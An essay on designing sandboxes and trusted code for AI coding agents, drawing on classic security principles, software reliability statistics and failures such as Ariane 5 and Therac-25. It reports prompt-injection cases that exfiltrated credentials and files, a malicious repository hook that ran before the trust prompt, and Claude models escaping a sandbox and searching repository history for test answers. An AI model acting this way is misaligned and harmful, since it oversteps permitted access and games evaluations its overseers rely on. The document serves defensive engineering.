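# Building safety-critical AI agent tooling from proven components and small designs

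## The design rule and the argument for it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. The model only produces text. Other programs turn that text into commands, file edits and network requests, and control which of these go through. Computer security has a rule, which took shape in the 1970s, that protective programs like these should use well-understood components and keep the part that everything else depends on small. The argument for this rule rests on several claims, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

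Safety-critical tooling is the software around an agent whose failure would let the agent cause harm or hide what it did. Much of the other software around an agent, such as the code that colours its output on the screen, can break without harming anyone. A coding agent on a developer's machine, for example, reads a repository (a project's source code with its history), runs commands, installs packages published by strangers, and proposes changes for a person to accept. It needs a sandbox, which is an environment that limits the files, devices and networks that the code inside can reach. It also needs credentials for the repository and a route to the package registry, though data can leave the sandbox by any route out. Its owner needs a log to reconstruct what the agent did.

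Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a shipped product of this sort. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the agent has access to the user's files, shell and network because a coding agent is of limited use without them. Its sandbox lets commands read files, confines their writes to the workspace and blocks network access by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox relies on existing tools for isolation, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Permitted traffic passes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that Anthropic says restricts the domains a process can contact.

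Even a well-behaved model needs an environment that restricts what it can do. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. The prompt included instructions to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach.

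### Economy of mechanism and the reference monitor

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The first, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. They said this applies to any part of any system but matters more for protection mechanisms, because normal use does not reveal all of their errors. People discover mistakes in a program's ordinary functions when they try to use them, but they don't notice a mistake that opens an unwanted path to a file, since their normal work doesn't involve trying improper paths. Finding such a mistake requires reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, which works only if the design is small and simple.

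A small program isn't necessarily simple. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give the example of a web script squeezed into 300 bytes of unreadable Perl, which is hard to check. The slides also warn about interactions between subsystems. If each pair needs a check, ten subsystems need 45 checks and twenty need 190. If every combination of two or more needs a check, the figures are 1,013 and over a million.

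Three years before the principles appeared, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had arrived at the same demand for smallness from a practical problem. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might write programs to attack it. Anderson and his panel proposed to build on a reference monitor, a part that checks every requested action against a policy and allows or refuses it. One can picture the policy as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in each cell. The panel set three requirements:

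- The monitor must be tamper-proof, since a checker that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- Every request must go through the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder called this complete mediation.
- The monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory area, but it suspended that check while the operating system was acting on the user's behalf, so some requests bypassed the monitor. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and test teams had already broken into it. The idea of isolating the security code so that people could scrutinise it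 was older. Weissman, who later sat on Anderson's panel, had made it a design goal in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*.

### Trusted code and attack surface

Anderson pointed out that if designers exempt some programs from complete mediation, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Engineers now call the whole apparatus the trusted computing base, where "trusted" means only that the security claim relies on it. It includes all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for that claim to hold.

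A coding agent's trusted computing base is easy to underestimate. According to Anthropic's documentation, the per-command sandbox in Claude Code does not cover the built-in tools, the hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) or the MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent more tools). A user who relies on that sandbox alone is also trusting all of these. The alternative is to run the entire agent process inside one larger boundary.

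The attack surface is the set of interfaces, inputs and stored data through which an adversary can affect a system. Measuring it is a separate problem, but one incident shows how much it can grow without any change in the amount of trusted code. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, and a proxy lets traffic out only to approved domains. One of these was Anthropic's own service address, which the product needs to function. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry an attacker's access key and hidden instructions. This is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The agent read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account at Anthropic's address, and the proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved. Approving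 that one domain had exposed every function that anyone could reach there, without adding any trusted code to the machine.

Anthropic's engineers fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which inspects traffic to that address and passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token. The repair added a program to the trusted code but reduced the attack surface, so judging it by lines of code alone would have made it look like a step backwards.

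### Two pieces of advice in one rule

The rule combines reuse with smallness, and people often state the two together. In practice *PW.4* of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, the US government's guidance on secure development, Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson tell organisations to reuse modules and services whose security has already been checked. They say this lowers costs, speeds up work and introduces fewer new vulnerabilities, and that reuse matters most for software with a security function, such as cryptography.

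A well-checked module may still be large. A team that adopted GCOS III in 1972 would have been reusing an existing commercial product, but one far too large to meet Anderson's size requirement. A new 200-line permission checker would be small but have no track record.

Anthropic's experience supports reuse, but less strongly than it first appears to. The hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the isolation tools gVisor and seccomp, which other people had hardened for years, all held up across its products, while its custom proxy failed. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. But the proxy applied its list correctly, and a respected off-the-shelf proxy with the same list would have let the same files out. The error was in the policy, which every team has to write for itself whatever components it reuses.

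"Reuse" is also a loose word, because a builder can reuse an idea, such as the reference monitor, a standard, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), an interface, or an implementation. Experts refined AES in an open process with published analyses (Smith, 2012). A programmer who writes new code to that standard benefits from the analysis of the cipher, but has to reuse an existing implementation to benefit from earlier testing of the code. The implementation behind a familiar interface can also change. The slides on *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* describe a file-transfer server that let remote users run the archiving program tar. This was fine until people installed GNU tar, which has an extra option that runs any command the caller names.

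The fourth thing is a running service, for which a past inspection gives the least assurance. A developer can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but Anthropic points out that the operator of a hosted tool can change its behaviour at any time after the customer approves it. A coding agent that downloads packages from a public registry relies on such a service, even if its owner chose the sandbox carefully.

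The most direct proposal to carry the 1975 principles over to agents is reuse of ideas. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, a position paper, ask builders to adopt four of them explicitly:

- defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, which is a later addition to the classic list
- least privilege, meaning that each part has only the permissions its task needs
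- complete mediation
- psychological acceptability, meaning protection that does not get in the user's way

The paper outlines a framework, AgentSandbox, in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and a disposable agent does each task with as little of that data as possible. Filters check what passes between the two agents and what goes to outside services. In a preliminary test with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with planted malicious instructions, attacks on AgentSandbox succeeded 4.34% of the time on average. Without any defence, the four attack success rates in the paper's results average 44.35%. (The 58.84% given in the text is the average share of tasks completed under attack.) The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 83.81% to 82.00%.

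Those are good numbers for one type of attack on a model that is now old, and the test does not separate the contribution of each principle. The four principles do not include economy of mechanism. The framework adds several mechanisms around the agent, and some of them are prompted language models, which nobody can inspect line by line in the way Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. Smith found that commercial and free software had already abandoned economy of mechanism, because developers promote each release on its added features and there is "no real market for simplicity".

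### The argument in six premises

The design rule is that builders should make agents' safety-critical tooling from proven components and keep the trusted part small. A proven component is one with a documented record of use, attack, review or formal proof under stated conditions. The argument for the rule depends on all of the following.

1. Flaws in protective code stay hidden in normal use.
2. A component's record of use and review in one setting is evidence about how it will behave in another.
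3. Components with long records hold fewer unknown flaws than new code does.
4. Less trusted code and fewer interfaces mean fewer flaws and cheaper review.
5. Builders can assemble the functions that agents need from proven components.
6. Reused layers of protection do not all fail together.

The security case for preferring an old sandbox to a new one depends on the claim that components with long records tend to have fewer unknown flaws. The claim about less code supports only keeping designs small, and it would hold even if reuse were a mistake. The two claims can favor different choices when the component with the longest record is large.

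Most of the premises are open to dispute. Premise 2 must hold even for a sandbox that confined ordinary server programs for ten years and now has to confine a model that generates its commands as it runs. Premise 5 looks weakest where an agent must keep instructions separate from the data it reads. Premise 6 concerns common-cause failure, in which several protections fail at once for the same reason. A builder who puts a container inside a virtual machine assumes that an attacker will need two separate flaws.

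### Why flaws in protective code stay hidden

Premise 1 is the best supported of the six. If the coding agent's sandbox wrongly refuses to let it read a test file, the build breaks and the developer complains within the hour. If the sandbox wrongly lets it read the private keys in the developer's home directory, nothing breaks. Saltzer and Schroeder based another principle, fail-safe defaults, on this difference. Under this principle, a mechanism should refuse anything that no rule explicitly permits. A mistake in such a mechanism tends to cause a wrong refusal, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to cause a wrong permission, which may go unnoticed. Attackers are the people best placed to notice a wrong permission, and they tend to exploit it rather than report it.

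Even deliberate testing can miss a security flaw, as *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* shows with an example from the mail program sendmail. Sendmail had a "wizard mode" that gave remote developers extra access after they entered a password. One variable switched the mode on and another held the password, and the compiler placed them in different regions of memory. To start faster in production, sendmail saved its configuration to a file by copying only some regions of memory. The copy included the switch but not the password, and sendmail required no password if the stored one was empty. The protection worked when developers tested it on their own machines, which didn't use the saved file. On production machines, anyone who knew about the mode could use it without a password, while mail continued to arrive as usual.

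Hiring people to attack a system can prove that it has a flaw, but Anderson pointed out that a failed attack leaves its security unknown, since the next team may be better. He added that no team known to the panel had yet failed. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed the difficulty to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

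Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which exploited code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, an attacker put a settings file with a hook into a repository. Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command ran first. A developer who opened only repositories without malicious files could have used the product every day without seeing a symptom. The logs may not reveal an attack afterwards either, because when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, they show a successful, authorised call.

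Agents do weaken the premise in one respect. The normal user of 1975 did not try improper paths, but a capable model sometimes does, even with no attacker involved. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Daily use of an agent therefore does a little of the testing that a penetration team would do, but the flaws it exposes may go unnoticed because the user sees only that the task succeeded. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and although many of those requests were surely harmless, Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more prompts they saw.

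Premise 1 also implies that a component's age alone says little about its security. If ordinary use does not reveal flaws in protective code, then ten years of ordinary use is only weak evidence that the flaws are absent. It is still some evidence, because some security flaws also cause crashes that users report. Ten years in which skilled people attacked the component and read its code is much stronger evidence, but outsiders may find it hard to tell which history a component has.

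## What makes a component proven

People call a component "proven" when it has run for a long time without failing, survived attacks, been reviewed by experts, or been mathematically proved to meet its specification. Premise 2 of the argument is that such a record in one setting is evidence of how the component will behave in another. How far this is true depends on the kind of record, because each kind relies on different features of the original setting.

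### Four kinds of evidence

A record of failure-free operation shows that failures are rare on the inputs users supply, but it doesn't cover inputs they never supply or failures they never notice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Nobody then knew how to measure how demanding an environment is, so nobody could use the failure rate at one site to predict the rate at another.

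Survival under attack shows that attackers with a certain amount of skill and time failed to break the parts they tried. This evidence doesn't cover attacks that succeeded unnoticed or parts that nobody thought worth attacking. A sandbox may have survived for years because it protected nothing valuable, and that changes once it protects an agent's cloud credentials.

Expert review can find flaws that no user or attacker has ever triggered, because reviewers follow the code's logic and don't have to wait for a failure. But a review covers one version, and reviewers often share the designers' assumptions about where the component will run.

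Only formal proof covers every input, including the ones an attacker would pick. But Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof can contain a mistake, and that someone who learns a proof is wrong knows nothing about the program's real failure rate. A more basic limit, they argued, is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case. Researchers have since proved the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, correct against its specification, though that proof also applies only to a formal description that may not match the real system.

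### What failure-free hours can support

Suppose that a component has handled n requests without a failure, that the requests are independent, and that each has the same unknown probability p of causing a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the luck needed falls to 5%:

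(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. The same calculation works for hours of operation. If a component has run for 30,000 hours without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about one in 10,000 hours. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

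Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the record. For an observer who begins in ignorance, the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30,000 failure-free hours there is thus an even chance of another 30,000, and about a 77% chance of getting through the next year.

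These results become discouraging when the required failure rate is very low. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But an observer without prior knowledge would need to have watched a program run for 10⁹ hours without failure, about 114,000 years on one machine, to give it even odds of running for another 10⁹ hours.

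Prior knowledge helps less than one might hope. In one example, an observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand. The observer then has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts, and the test adds almost nothing. The developers' reputation isn't enough either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still about one chance in twelve that the next product falls short.

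Longer debugging also brings diminishing returns, because it first removes the faults that cause the most frequent failures. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 hours, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 hours. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

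A popular program running on a million machines collects 10⁹ hours of operation in about six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini accept that large numbers of copies can demonstrate very high reliability, and they mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But they deny that anyone can establish such a figure before the product has seen a great deal of use. The hours also count only if somebody would have noticed the failures. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes being asked to assess a proposal to put software into new American power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without failure. One installation running for fifty years gives about 438,000 hours, enough to support a rate of one failure in 146,000 hours if the failure records are complete.

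Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that its software doesn't need such extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards separate protections. The owner of a coding agent can similarly give it credentials that expire quickly and give access to only one repository, so that a sandbox failure does less damage.

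### The "proven in use" claim in IEC 61508

In industrial safety, IEC 61508 is the international standard for the safety functions of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Suppliers normally follow its development procedures, but they can instead claim that a component with a long operating history is "proven in use". The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of operation, and SIL 4 allows less than one in 100 million.

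According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), the requirements for this claim are very demanding. The user of the component needs at least:

- a formal system for collecting reliability data, which separates safe failures from dangerous ones
- a way to judge from the data how safe the component is and whether it suits the intended use
- evidence that the new application is clearly comparable
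- records of the hours in use
- evidence about the manufacturer's management, quality and configuration systems
- records of firmware revisions
- proof that someone regularly reviews and updates the reliability data

Showing that a component is proven does not remove the requirements on hardware architecture, estimates of random hardware failures or the system's response to detected faults, according to Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment. If the earlier conditions of use differ in any way from the new ones, the claim that the component is proven also needs analysis and testing.

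Few of the tools that confine agents would qualify as "proven in use" by the standard applied in a chemical plant. Users of an open-source sandbox mostly report the safe failures, in which it blocks something it should have allowed, and usually nobody counts the hours of use. "Proven" therefore means something much weaker in ordinary software engineering.

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) argues that even the standard is too lenient about software, because it requires only that the old and new uses be "sufficiently similar". Ladkin imagines a supplier whose temperature sensors have run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The supplier replaces a discontinued chip with a compatible one and sells the sensor to a plant where extreme heat, rare at the earlier sites, occurs for a few hours every day. The new chips raise more error conditions in such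 heat. The third time four of them occur together, the space for logging them overflows and the software stops. This had never happened at the earlier plants, because operators shut the plant down after each episode and the software restarted with it. The sensor now fails every two weeks, while SIL 1 allows about one failure in ten years.

Ladkin's statistical conditions are stricter than the standard's. The inputs must have the same distribution in the old and new uses, and the records must capture every failure. In his example, the inputs had changed and the logger was the part that failed. The same version must also have run for enough hours. Once the supplier repairs the logging code, the half-million hours are from a version it no longer sells.

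For SIL 1, Ladkin asks for 300,000 failure-free hours for 90% confidence and 460,000 for 95%. By the calculation above, these figures give 95% and 99%, so his confidence levels are conservative. *Determining Software Safety*, by the consultancy exida, notes that the standard's annex on such methods includes a warning that only people competent in statistical analysis should use them.

Daniels and Tudor rejected altogether the idea of modeling software runs as independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples do not meet the conditions for using the model. Even if he is right about the mathematics, the model is of little help to a builder when the available records also fail to meet those conditions.

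### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The condition about identical inputs doesn't hold for security, because an attacker doesn't draw requests from the distribution of ordinary use. Suppose a program that checks file access gives the wrong answer for one path name in a trillion, and ordinary requests use random path names. A billion ordinary requests would have only about one chance in a thousand of revealing the flaw. If none failed, the 3/n rule would correctly put the failure rate for ordinary requests below three in a billion. But an attacker who has read the code can send the bad path name first, and the program is certain to fail on that request.

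The p in the formula is the share of ordinary requests that trigger a flaw. An attacker needs only one such request, so protection depends on how hard it is to find, which p doesn't measure.

A history of failed attacks can support a judgement about how much effort a break would take, but it doesn't yield a failure rate, even if we count attackers instead of hours. If n independent attackers had tried and failed, 3/n would be an upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds, provided that the next one resembles the others. Attackers don't meet these conditions, because they read each other's work, choose targets for what they protect, and get better tools. Once one of them publishes a method, the rest can succeed with it.

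Even when nobody is attacking, an agent sends a sandbox more unusual inputs than a server program does. A server program makes much the same requests every day, while a coding agent writes new commands for each task and tries something else when one fails, so it uses parts of the sandbox that the server program never used. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker chooses the sandbox's inputs through the agent.

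### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement.

One part of this software aligned the unit's sensors before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that a countdown interrupted in the last seconds could restart without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and didn't require it. The Board presumed that the project kept it because engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

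Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight. After about 37 seconds, the alignment code tried to convert a number related to that speed from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too big, so the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and a backup can take over. The backup ran the same software and had already stopped for the same reason. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

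The engineers had analysed the conversions in the old code, found seven variables that could cause such an error, and protected four of them. To limit the processor's workload, they left the other three unprotected, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked these beliefs against flight data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

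The full-flight simulations didn't find the error because they used software models in place of the real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. A ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. The reviews also missed it, and the Board counted the review process as a contributory factor. The code didn't include the reason for leaving the three variables unprotected, so an outside reviewer had little chance of questioning that decision.

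On Ariane 5, reusing a proven component also conflicted with keeping the design small. The code that failed did nothing useful in flight, so a designer following economy of mechanism would have removed it. But that would have changed the component, and its good record applied only to the unchanged version.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that kept the machine from operating unsafely. For the Therac-25, AECL moved much of this work into software and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protections. It adapted the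 software from the still older Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20.

Two of the overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. An operator entered a treatment, noticed a mistake, and corrected the beam type within the roughly eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets. The program checked for corrections only at the start of that period, so it kept the old beam settings while another routine moved the turntable to the position for the new beam type. Only a practised operator typed fast enough to cause this. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault until the clinic's physicist told him to enter the data quickly.

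The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students were triggering the error by editing the settings in unusual ways, and that the protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. The software had been failing all along, but its users saw only blown fuses. The Therac-20's good safety record depended on both the software and the circuits, but AECL reused only the software in the Therac-25.

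AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded remaining software errors, on the grounds that testing on a simulator and use in the field had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justification. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, he said he meant hours of use. Even without a single failure, 2,700 hours of use would support only a claim that the software fails no more than about once every 900 hours.

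### Leveson's criticism and the reply

Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused or off-the-shelf software is safer because it has had extensive use. They argue that safety is a quality of the whole system in which software runs, not of the software alone. They add that rewriting all the software to get a clean and simple design may be safer in many cases. Hardware protections like those that hid the Therac-20's fault have also become less independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published thirty years later, Leveson observes that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them.

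A defender of reuse can reply that the two accidents show the danger of unexamined assumptions rather than of reuse itself. Ariane 5's developers assumed that a number would stay within its old range, and the Therac-25's developers assumed that the software had been safe without help from the hardware. They could have written down and tested either assumption. Littlewood and Strigini, who are not optimistic about software, still list the reuse of tried and trusted designs with known dependability among the practices that make a system safer and easier to evaluate.

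The Therac-25 offers some evidence for reuse. AECL wrote its own program to schedule the machine's tasks instead of using a standard operating system. That program had no real way to coordinate tasks that shared data, and the resulting timing errors played an important part in the accidents.

The reply is right, but examination is harder than it suggests. The Ariane engineers examined the dangerous conversions and still reached the wrong conclusion about one of them. Old code seldom comes with a list of its assumptions, which is why the Ariane Board wanted every mission-critical device to have a declaration of its operating limits. When such a list is missing and the component is large, identifying the assumptions can take more effort than writing a small replacement. Leveson and Turner's advice to rewrite is most convincing in that situation, when the function needed is small and easy to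 specify.

### Questions to ask before carrying a record over

A builder who wants to rely on a component's record in an agent system can ask five questions. A "no" means the builder has to test or analyse again something the old record doesn't cover, but it doesn't rule the component out.

1. Is it the same version? A fix can introduce a new fault, and a security tool that receives frequent patches may never collect many hours on any one version. The builder needs to know what changed since the version that people attacked, reviewed or proved correct.
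2. Is the configuration the same? A sandbox with a fine record protects little if someone gives it access to the whole home directory so that the agent can find its tools.
3. Does the agent use the same features? An option that nobody switched on in the old setting has no record. The builder should also look for features that will run although the agent doesn't need them, like the alignment code on Ariane 5.
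4. Is the environment the same? This includes the range of inputs and whatever else was catching the component's failures. A sandbox that worked well on servers with separate network filtering may have depended on that filtering, and a developer's laptop may not have it.
5. Is the adversary the same? A sandbox that has confined only an organisation's own programs has a record against accidents. Around a coding agent it also has to withstand attackers, and the credentials within reach may be worth far more to them than anything the old programs held.

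## Whether older code is safer

Premise 3 is that components with long records have fewer unknown flaws than new code. Nobody can count unknown flaws, so researchers study known ones, work out when each entered the code, and estimate how quickly the number of remaining flaws falls. Their results mostly support the premise, though the size of the effect varies widely between projects. But in 2026 AI systems began to find flaws ten or twenty years old in some of the world's most closely reviewed software, so a long record may now be weaker evidence of safety than it was.

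### How flaws thin out with age

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports on Android's memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. These flaws are common in C and C++, while languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that people kept finding and fixing flaws in the old code and introduced fewer new ones because they wrote less new unsafe code.

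The explanation rests on a simple model. If people are equally likely to find a flaw in any year of its life, the share of flaws still in the code after t years is

e^(−t/L)

where L is the average lifetime, the time from a flaw's arrival in the code to its repair. In Google's own projects L is about 2.5 years, so about 14% of the flaws remain after five years and their density is 7.4 times lower than in new code. With an average of 4.1 years, which comes from a wider sample of open-source projects, about 30% remain and the density is 3.4 times lower.

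Google calculated both figures from the lifetimes of flaws, not by comparing counts of flaws in new and five-year-old code. The calculation leaves out any flaw that nobody has found, because it has no recorded lifetime. Suppose a module starts with 100 flaws, of which people find 50 at Android's rate and the other 50 are too hard for anyone to find. After five years about 57 remain, so the density has fallen by less than half, but the recorded lifetimes would still suggest a 7.4-fold drop.

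The effect also differs between projects. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used the wider sample of 5,914 reported flaws from 11 open-source projects. Flaws lasted about two years on average in Chromium, the browser code behind Google Chrome, and about seven in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. At OpenSSL's rate, five years of ageing would only halve the density of flaws.

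Google's focus on memory safety may matter less than one would expect, because Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in how long different types of flaw lasted within Linux, Firefox or Chromium. But the formula compares old code with new code of the same kind. A new sandbox written in Rust starts without most of the memory errors that an old one in C may still contain, so its builder gives up less by abandoning the old code than the formula implies. Google recommends using memory-safe languages for new code and keeping mature code, because rewriting code brings less benefit the older it gets.

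### OpenBSD

Some researchers doubted that finding flaws improved software. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for many years, which would mean that finding them hardly reduces the number left. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. If flaws in OpenBSD kept turning up at a constant rate, less careful projects would presumably do no better.

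The researchers traced 140 flaws, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Progress was slow, and it took more than two and a half years for people to report half of the old flaws found during the study. The best-fitting statistical model implied that about a third of the old flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended.

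Vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill, so some of the fall could be because people lost interest in the old code. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both programs become less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Firefox's flaws had shorter lifetimes than OpenBSD's, yet its density of flaws was almost ten times higher, so finding flaws quickly doesn't mean that few are left.

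Per line, old code has less of an advantage than the decline in reported flaws suggests. The code in the 1998 release, all of which predated the study, had 5.8 reported flaws per million lines in the four years after that release. Code that the next seven versions added or changed had about 6.2 per million lines in its own first four years. The true difference is probably larger, because renamed files inflated the line counts for the newer code.

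Code new to version 2.4 had the highest flaw density, at 33 per million lines by the end of the study. That version added OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which together accounted for five of its 14 flaws. Ozment and Schechter suggest that security code attracts more searchers. It may also be harder to write correctly. Either way, a new permission checker for an agent is the kind of code in which people found the most flaws.

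### The quiet period after a release

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) seem to contradict all this in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*. They examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers, and recorded when someone first publicly reported an exploitable flaw in each release. Ordinary bugs turn up fastest just after a release, when the easy ones are still there. But in 62% of the releases, the time from release to the first reported security flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days.

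If flaws were found at random at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second in 50% of releases, so 62% is a moderate effect. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, where a constant rate would give 1. Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period to attackers having to learn an unfamiliar program. As evidence, they report that 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, and that the ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to the release. They call familiarity a "contraindication for software reuse", since an attacker has less to study when more of the code is old.

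The 77% figure is weaker evidence against reuse than it looks, because most of any new release is old code. In OpenBSD, only 2% to 14% of the lines in each new version were new or altered. If the other programs were similar, old code supplied 86% to 98% of the lines but only 77% of the first flaws. Clark and colleagues had no way to measure the share of old code in closed-source programs, so nobody can check this for their whole sample. Another of their findings does count against careless reuse. About a fifth of the first flaws were public before the release containing them came out, which means developers had shipped old code without its repairs.

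Their results fit with the OpenBSD studies once we separate three quantities: the flaws present in a program, the flaws that somebody knows about, and the ease with which a searcher can find another one. Roughly,

new findings per month ≈ undiscovered flaws × chance of finding a given flaw in an hour × hours of searching

Suppose an old sandbox has 10 undiscovered flaws and a new one has 40, and people spend 100 hours a month searching each. The searchers know the old sandbox well and have a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of finding any given flaw, so they find about one a month. They are less familiar with the new sandbox, where the chance is 1 in 10,000, so they find about 0.4 a month. The new sandbox appears safer although it has four times as many flaws. Once searchers know it equally well, they find about four a month. Growing familiarity can raise the discovery rate over months, as Clark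 and colleagues saw, and having fewer flaws left to find can lower it over years, as in OpenBSD.

A private sandbox for a coding agent can go months without a reported flaw simply because nobody has studied it. AI systems probably shorten this period, since a model can read an unfamiliar program far faster than a person.

### Old flaws that AI systems found

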